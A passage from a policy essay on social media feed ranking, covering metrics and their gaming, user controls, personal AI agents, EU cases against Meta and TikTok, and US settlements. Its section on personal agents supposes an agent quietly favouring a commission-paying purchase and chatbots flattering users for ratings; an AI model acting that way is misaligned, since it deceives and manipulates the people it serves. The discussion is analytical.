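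Ordinary experiments would miss the problem. If a platform tests a new ranking on a small group of users, the chess player's audience hardly changes and nobody leaves. If it introduces the ranking for nearly everyone, the chess player leaves and disappears from the holdout group's feeds too, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the loss. To measure how creators respond, the platform has to vary the attention they get, as Facebook did when it gave a random 2 per cent of creators more prominence. Posting rose slightly, which suggests that most creators don't respond strongly to a modest increase in attention. The experiment didn't test how many would leave if they lost their audience, or whether the extra attention changed what they posted.

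### Which metrics survive

Even after a company finds a metric that is accurate and hard to game, it has to decide whether to keep it. Facebook faced this choice over a part of MSI that ranked a post higher in the feed if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

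Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed going further. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to improve well-being, but two years later it was judging fixes to the metric by whether they lowered it. In August 2021, after user surveys and heavy public criticism, the company began extending tests of a similar change for political content. Whether a company keeps a metric can therefore depend on outside pressure as well as business results.

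A platform can influence a survey's results by choosing which question to ask. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tested different questions to find ones whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. The answers to such a question can be a legitimate reason to demote posts that users dislike. But if a company chooses a question because the answers support a decision it has already made, they are no longer independent evidence that users agree.

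Companies keep other questions because they help the business. In Meta's retention study, the question about returning did, while "Was this video worth your time?" did not. Choosing metrics this way can narrow the measurement gap, because the company keeps those that better predict what brings people back. But it leaves the incentive gap unchanged, because the company discards the metrics that would help users at its expense.

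A company can also adopt a change in a form that has little effect. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes an effort at Facebook and Instagram to make like counts on posts less visible. Hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent, though it had no measurable effect on general well-being. According to an internal document, 0.72 per cent of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default, almost 50 times as many.

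Companies sometimes reject better metrics for reasons other than greed. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that companies keep their results secret from one another, so smaller and newer platforms may not know that quality is good for business. Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, added that it is hard to persuade anyone to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years. Publishing results could help, but only where the better metric would benefit the company.

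### When an imperfect metric still helps

These limits apply to engagement too, so they are no reason to prefer it. A platform has to rank by something, and a poor metric can be better than the one it replaces. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Although people use negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

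A new metric helps most if its errors differ from those of the metrics already in use. Two metrics that each have a correlation of 0.2 with what users want will together have a correlation of 0.28 if their errors are unrelated. If they make the same errors, the second adds nothing. This is a reason to combine behavioural metrics with surveys, since people may click on a post and then rate it poorly.

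The platform must also limit how strongly it optimizes the metric. In the example of a thousand posts with ten pieces of bait, the metric was useful for finding the best hundred posts but disastrous for finding the best ten. A platform can cap the weight of any one prediction, or use a metric to remove the worst posts without relying on it to pick the best. These limits reduce the damage the metric's errors can do, though they don't remove the errors. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) warns that naive use of a metric can undermine its original goal, and that some forms of this problem are unavoidable.

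A better metric will improve content only if creators find it easier to raise the metric by making something good than by cheating. Immorlica and colleagues assume that cheating is the easier way to raise engagement, which is why the creators in their model use so many tricks. Surveys of randomly chosen viewers should be harder to game than counts of comments, because a creator can't organise fans to answer them. But a creator can still game a survey by flattering the viewers who happen to be asked.

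Finally, the platform needs to check the metric against something it isn't optimising, over a period long enough for creators to adapt. It could introduce a ranking in some countries before others, so that publishers and users adapt together. But countries differ in many other ways, and there are few of them to compare. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that current business practices make the failures of metrics worse. A check will do little to correct this unless a bad result is enough to stop a launch, even when engagement has gone up.

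## Who sets the objective: users, independent services, courts and regulators

A platform that judges its own metrics can overrule any result it dislikes, so several remedies let someone else decide what a feed should aim for. Users could choose through settings, an outside company could rank the posts, or a court or regulator could impose conditions. The platform would still want profit under any of these remedies. A rule that only limits what it may do leaves it free to seek profit in every other way, while a penalty can change which feed is most profitable.

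### Settings, defaults and plain-language requests

Few users change how their feed works. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised, most platforms said only a few per cent of their users use any control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the ranked feed. In Meta's surveys, young people said that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming".

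Low uptake of an optional setting doesn't show that people are content with the default. Only 0.72 per cent of Meta's users chose to hide like counts, but 35 per cent kept them hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were alike, 65 per cent cared enough to bring the counts back, fewer than 1 per cent cared enough to hide them, and about 34 per cent kept whatever Meta gave them. Whoever sets the default makes the choice for that third of users. The figures also make a default look less paternalistic than a ban, since most people who disliked having the counts hidden restored them.

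Australia has proposed an opt-out, which would leave the ranked feed as the default. If people used it at the rate they used Twitter's, at least nine in ten would keep the ranked feed. Platforms can choose to encourage more people to use such controls. Some explain the controls to new users, prompt people to use them or put them on every item, and one platform showed that such methods can raise participation as much as tenfold.

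Even a control that people use may not do much. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU law on large platforms, alleged that TikTok's "not interested" button may fail to change the feed because the algorithm gives priority to viewing time. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed scores each video by the share a girl will probably watch, minus a penalty if she has tapped "not interested" on similar ones. She has tapped it on weight-loss clips, but would still watch 90 per cent of one, compared with 60 per cent of a cookery clip, so the cookery clip ranks first only if the penalty is above 0.3. If the penalty starts at 0.4 and halves after a week, the weight-loss clip then ranks first again, although she has not changed her mind.

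Users could also tell a feed what they want in ordinary sentences. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop doubted that people who rarely tap a button would write whole sentences, and doubted that an AI assistant would know enough about each post to follow such requests. Language models have since made it much easier to classify posts, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and Piccardi's trial on X showed with live feeds. Getting people to say what they want is still hard, and the Compass extension managed it only by having software suggest part of the request.

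Plain language has an advantage over buttons because users can describe what they want from a whole session. The late-night viewer could write "stop after twenty minutes on weeknights", which no rating of a single video can express. But any setting restricts the platform only for the people who use it. The company earns more from everyone else, so it has little commercial reason to make the setting easy to find.

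### Letting users choose who ranks

With an independent ranker, the platform would no longer decide the order of posts. It would still store posts, remove illegal ones and gather the posts to be ranked. It would then send these to a service the user had chosen, along with any personal data the user had agreed to share. The service would return the posts in its own order, and the platform would display them with its advertisements in between.

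The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's browser extension was a limited version of this, since it mostly reordered posts that the platforms had already picked. A full version would need the platforms to open their systems, and a company that makes money from its ranking is unlikely to do that unless a law requires it.

Someone would have to pay for the service. Donors may fund an experiment such as the Challenge, but they are unlikely to fund a service for billions of people indefinitely. A service funded by advertising would have the same incentive as the platform to keep people scrolling. Users could pay a fee, and the platform might want compensation too. If a ranker cut time on Facebook by 7 per cent, as two of the rankers in the Challenge did, and revenue fell in line with time, Facebook would lose about 22 cents of the $3.18 a month it once earned from the average user. The sum would be several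 times larger in rich countries, where advertisers pay more, but many people there could still afford it.

Paying the ranker differently would narrow the incentive gap but would not close the measurement gap. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that even an altruistic outsider who can record only behaviour must favour whatever people engage with. A new ranker could be at a greater disadvantage than the platform, because it would have fewer users to learn from and no long-running experiments. Its best hope would be to ask its users directly. People who had chosen and paid for it might answer more readily than a platform's users do, but nobody has shown that they would.

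A better argument for independent rankers is that people would choose them as they choose a newspaper, away from the feed and with time to compare. Competing services give people more of whatever guides their choices, so having people choose before they start scrolling, rather than late at night in the feed, should reward rankers they are glad to have used. Someone who enjoys hostile posts could still choose a ranker that shows more of them, which would not help the people those posts ridicule.

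The platform would also keep control of notifications, autoplay and the pool of candidate posts. If only a few per cent of users switched, creators would keep writing posts to do well in the platform's own ranking, and the independent services would have to choose among those posts. The student who uses an app only because her friends do would find it just as hard to leave.

### Personal AI agents

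With an AI agent, a user might not need to open the feed at all. At 6 p.m., the late-night viewer might ask one to pass on news from six close friends and ignore everything else until morning. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that could do this. Such an agent would act as a mediator on the user's side, but who paid for it would matter a great deal.

Meta earns almost 98 per cent of its revenue from advertising. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, and that the news site 404 Media bought some and found that advertisers could target people by the topics of their conversations. Both companies have customers who would pay to influence what their agents recommend, though this doesn't show that advertising affects those recommendations.

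Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop. One model is worth 8 to the user and pays the agent's owner nothing, while another is worth 7 and pays a commission of 3. The agent will choose the second if it gives the commission more than a third of the weight it gives to the user's benefit. The user still gets a decent laptop and may never suspect that the commission affected the choice. A feed shows people several items and lets them scroll past the ones they don't like, which leaves a record of what they rejected. An agent that buys for them leaves no such record, so outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether the system served its user.

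Even an honest agent could learn to satisfy users in the moment at the expense of their long-run interests. Denton and colleagues warn of this risk in chatbots trained on immediate satisfaction, because extensive affirmation can win good ratings while giving people less practice at handling disagreement. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. Similarly, someone who relied on an agent to choose all their news might rate every summary highly while slowly losing the ability to judge a source.

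Personal agents are therefore a new intermediary, and whether they serve the user's interests depends on how they are funded and trained. Charging a subscription removes one conflict of interest, but the provider still has an incentive to make cancelling difficult. The law could also forbid providers from taking undisclosed payments from sellers, much as it forbids lawyers from taking secret payments from the other side. European regulation is already moving in this direction. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to some of the same duties as the largest social networks.

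### The European cases against Meta and TikTok

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest services to assess the risks they create, including how the design of their recommenders contributes to them. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The DSA limits how a company pursues its objective but doesn't tell it what to maximise.

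In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook break these rules. It said Meta had failed to assess the risks of autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations, and had disregarded information about how long minors used its apps at night (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission also objected that people can easily dismiss the apps' time-management tools. It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

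The November case against TikTok deals more directly with the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of the same. Officials quoted in Martin (2026), *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, said they were "addressing a business model". They had analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. In their view, the harm comes from repetition, because one clip about what someone eats in a day is innocuous but several hundred may not be.

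TikTok recognises this danger in its risk report and calls it "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium" partly because of how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the videos that create this danger break no rules, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth similar video in a row. TikTok's main safeguard is to space out similar videos, but TikTok doesn't disclose in the report how much repetition it allows. With a limit of one video in ten, someone who watched 300 videos a day could still see 30 similar ones.

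The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. This is close to judging a feed by what people would choose when they are not scrolling. It would also remove most of TikTok's information, because users like or comment on only a small share of the videos they watch. Likes would have more influence, although they are also a form of engagement.

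Both companies reject the findings. Meta replied that the Commission didn't accurately take into account "the significant steps we've taken to protect teens" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In a statement to Gizmodo, it had called the Commission's earlier February finding on its addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless".

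Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. This criticism has some merit, because no operative provision of the DSA uses the words "addictive design", but Article 34 does require companies to consider the design of their recommender systems. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the Commission may force a redesign that could "shatter" a platform's value to creators and advertisers. The available evidence suggests a smaller loss. In the 2020 election study, switching off Facebook's ranking cut time spent there by 20 per cent, which would be expensive but not ruinous.

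None of these findings is a final decision. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The November finding was the fifth preliminary one against TikTok. The German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

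### Proposed European rules

The Commission has proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, that would make some of these demands explicit. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 9 of the KIDS Act, a proposal concerning minors from September 2026, would forbid social media and video platforms to operate in ways that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Its examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and schemes that make them return regularly or lose a benefit. Children under 13 could not have their own accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 would need a parent-supervised account with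 screen time capped at an hour a day. Platforms would have to apply the design rules to all users except those they had established were over 18. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree before the proposal can become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

The proposal would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could avoid relying "solely" on engagement by adding another signal with too little weight to change the ranking. In the earlier example, the clock video ranked above the prank video only if the survey prediction had a weight above 0.25. With a weight of 0.01, the prank video would still come first. To have any effect, the rule would need to test how much the feed changes as well as which signals go into it.

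The Digital Fairness Act may mainly offer adults controls. Writing shortly before its publication, Isola expected it to require accessible and effective ways to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. If those features are on by default, the like-count figures suggest that many people who don't want them will leave them on.

### The American settlement

American courts have moved faster than the Commission. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube. A trial of Meta on claims by a group of states began in August, and on August 26 Meta agreed to settle for up to $17.1 billion, to be paid to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The settlement ended the case before the court decided whether Meta's design was unlawful, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

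Meta also agreed to change its products for under-18s. *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* (Stonelake, 2026) sets out the terms. Stonelake worked at Meta for 15 years and is now suing the company, but the terms are public.

| Change for under-18s | How it will apply |
|---|---|
| Limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | By default |
| Block on most use from midnight to 6 a.m. | By default |
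| Hidden like counts | By default |
| Muting of most notifications in school hours | By default |
| Chronological feed without personalisation | Only if the teenager chooses it |
| Restrictions on autoplay | Only if the teenager chooses them |

Parents can override several of the protections, and the time limits don't cover messaging. An independent auditor will produce five annual reports. Meta has until late December 2026 to offer the chronological feed and until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes, so nobody can yet measure their effects.

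The defaults govern how long and when teenagers use the apps. The only change to ranking is an option that few are likely to choose, so the recommender's objective will stay much the same for most of them. The cap somewhat reduces Meta's incentive to make recommendations more engaging, because once a teenager reaches two hours, they can't increase that teenager's time on the apps that day. But Meta still gains by keeping every teenager on the apps up to the limit.

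Meta's chief legal officer said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", naming TikTok and YouTube. This argument serves Meta's interests, but it is also reasonable. If teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram spend the next hour on TikTok, Meta loses income and the teenagers gain little sleep. A law that bound every company would avoid this problem. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* (Mackiewicz, 2026) reports that by late September Congress was considering two such bills with support from both parties, and the House had passed one of them.

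California has gone further than the settlement. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, reports that the state has outlawed both personalised feeds and autoplay for that age group. Platforms can still pursue engagement in other ways. For example, a feed that showed every fifteen-year-old the same most-liked videos would rank by engagement without being personalised. Chronological feeds also have drawbacks, such as the larger share of untrustworthy content they showed adults on Facebook in the 2020 experiments.

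### The free-speech objection

Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging California's law in federal court. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that the courts should block the law. The constitutional argument is that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper, so a government that dictates the order of a feed interferes with speech. Teenagers also have an interest in finding things to read and watch, which a personalised feed helps them do.

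In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted much of the comparison between ranking a feed and editing a newspaper, but left open whether the comparison extends to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. Ranking by predicted clicks alone doesn't involve an editor's judgment about what deserves the front page. On that reasoning, a platform's claim to First Amendment protection is weakest when it ranks purely by engagement and stronger when it also applies its own standards of quality. Large platforms use both engagement and quality standards, so courts may find it hard to separate the two.

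Rules differ in how much they interfere with speech. A default time limit doesn't restrict content, and people can change it. The Commission's TikTok case comes closer to regulating content. Its officials stress that they aren't asking TikTok to remove anything, but they are asking it to show fewer lawful videos on certain themes. Someone who is depressed may find comfort in hearing from others who are, and a feed that showed fewer such videos could leave them feeling more alone, as hiding toxic posts seems to have done. The Commission has a stronger case when a user has asked to see less of something and the feed keeps showing it, because enforcing that request protects the user's choice.

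Settlements avoid the constitutional problem because the company consents. Stonelake thinks Congress could not require every company to follow the terms Meta accepted, because a broad mandate would not survive constitutional review. In the United States, lawsuits may therefore achieve changes that legislation can't, but only against companies that have reason to fear losing.

### What a penalty changes

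A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more than it earns. Suppose a feature that the Commission objects to brings in an extra 1 per cent of worldwide turnover each year. The platform can remove it now, or keep it until there is a final decision, and then, if it loses, pay a fine and remove it. Ignoring discounting, it should remove the feature now only if

probability of a fine × size of the fine > extra income per year × years until the decision

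| Years until the decision | Extra income by then | Probability needed if the fine is 6% of turnover | Probability needed if the fine is 2% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% | No probability is high enough |
| 5 | 5% | 83% | No probability is high enough |

If a regulator is slow, a company can profit from an infringement even when it is certain to be fined. The Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary finding. It can set a higher fine for a longer infringement, which offsets some of the delay, but only up to the cap. A company may also avoid the fine by making concessions late in the case. TikTok did this in a separate part of its case, on advertising transparency, which the Commission closed in December 2025 in return for binding commitments.

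If the feature earned only 0.1 per cent of turnover a year, a 5 per cent chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make removal worthwhile after three years. Penalties of this size should therefore work well against minor features that harm users but badly against the ranking objective, which platforms have the most to lose by changing.

Meta's settlement, at up to $17.1 billion, is larger than the biggest fine the DSA would allow. That fine is 6 per cent of annual turnover, or about $15.5 billion at Meta's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. A 1 per cent loss of advertising revenue would take nearly seven years to cost the company as much as the settlement. But Meta's reason to behave differently in future comes from the auditor, the court that enforces the agreement and the prospect of more lawsuits, not from the money it owes for past conduct.

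Liability can do more than a design rule if the amount depends on the harm. Suppose a platform can choose among three feeds, with the following invented values per user:

| Feed | Profit | Harm to the user | Profit if the platform expects to pay for half the harm | Profit if it expects to pay for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Hard to put down | 12 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Very hard to put down | 13 | 9 | 8.5 | 4 |

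Without liability, the platform picks the third feed. If it expects to pay for half the harm it causes, it picks the second, and if it expects to pay for all of it, the calm one becomes the most profitable. The company wants profit in every case, but liability gives its engineers a commercial reason to look for ways to make the feed less harmful, including ones no regulator has thought of, whereas a ban on autoplay gives them a reason only to comply.

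In practice, a platform pays only for harm that someone can prove. Courts can estimate the cost of a teenager's medical treatment more easily than the cost of an adult's lost sleep, and they can hardly estimate the harm to a student who would rather the app didn't exist. Platforms would reduce the harms that courts recognise and might neglect the rest, as they do with anything a metric leaves out.

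Liability can also discourage a company from finding out what harm it does. The like-count figures became public because Massachusetts quoted an internal Meta document in a lawsuit, and a cautious lawyer might now advise against writing such documents. The DSA creates the opposite incentive because failing to look for a risk is itself a breach. The Commission's findings against both Meta and TikTok begin with inadequate risk assessments.

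Better measurement also puts some users at risk. TikTok withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10 per cent of its users, who served as a control group. According to an internal review that Martin describes, the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. But control groups are the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, so a regulator that demands proof will have to decide which users a platform may leave unprotected, and for how long.
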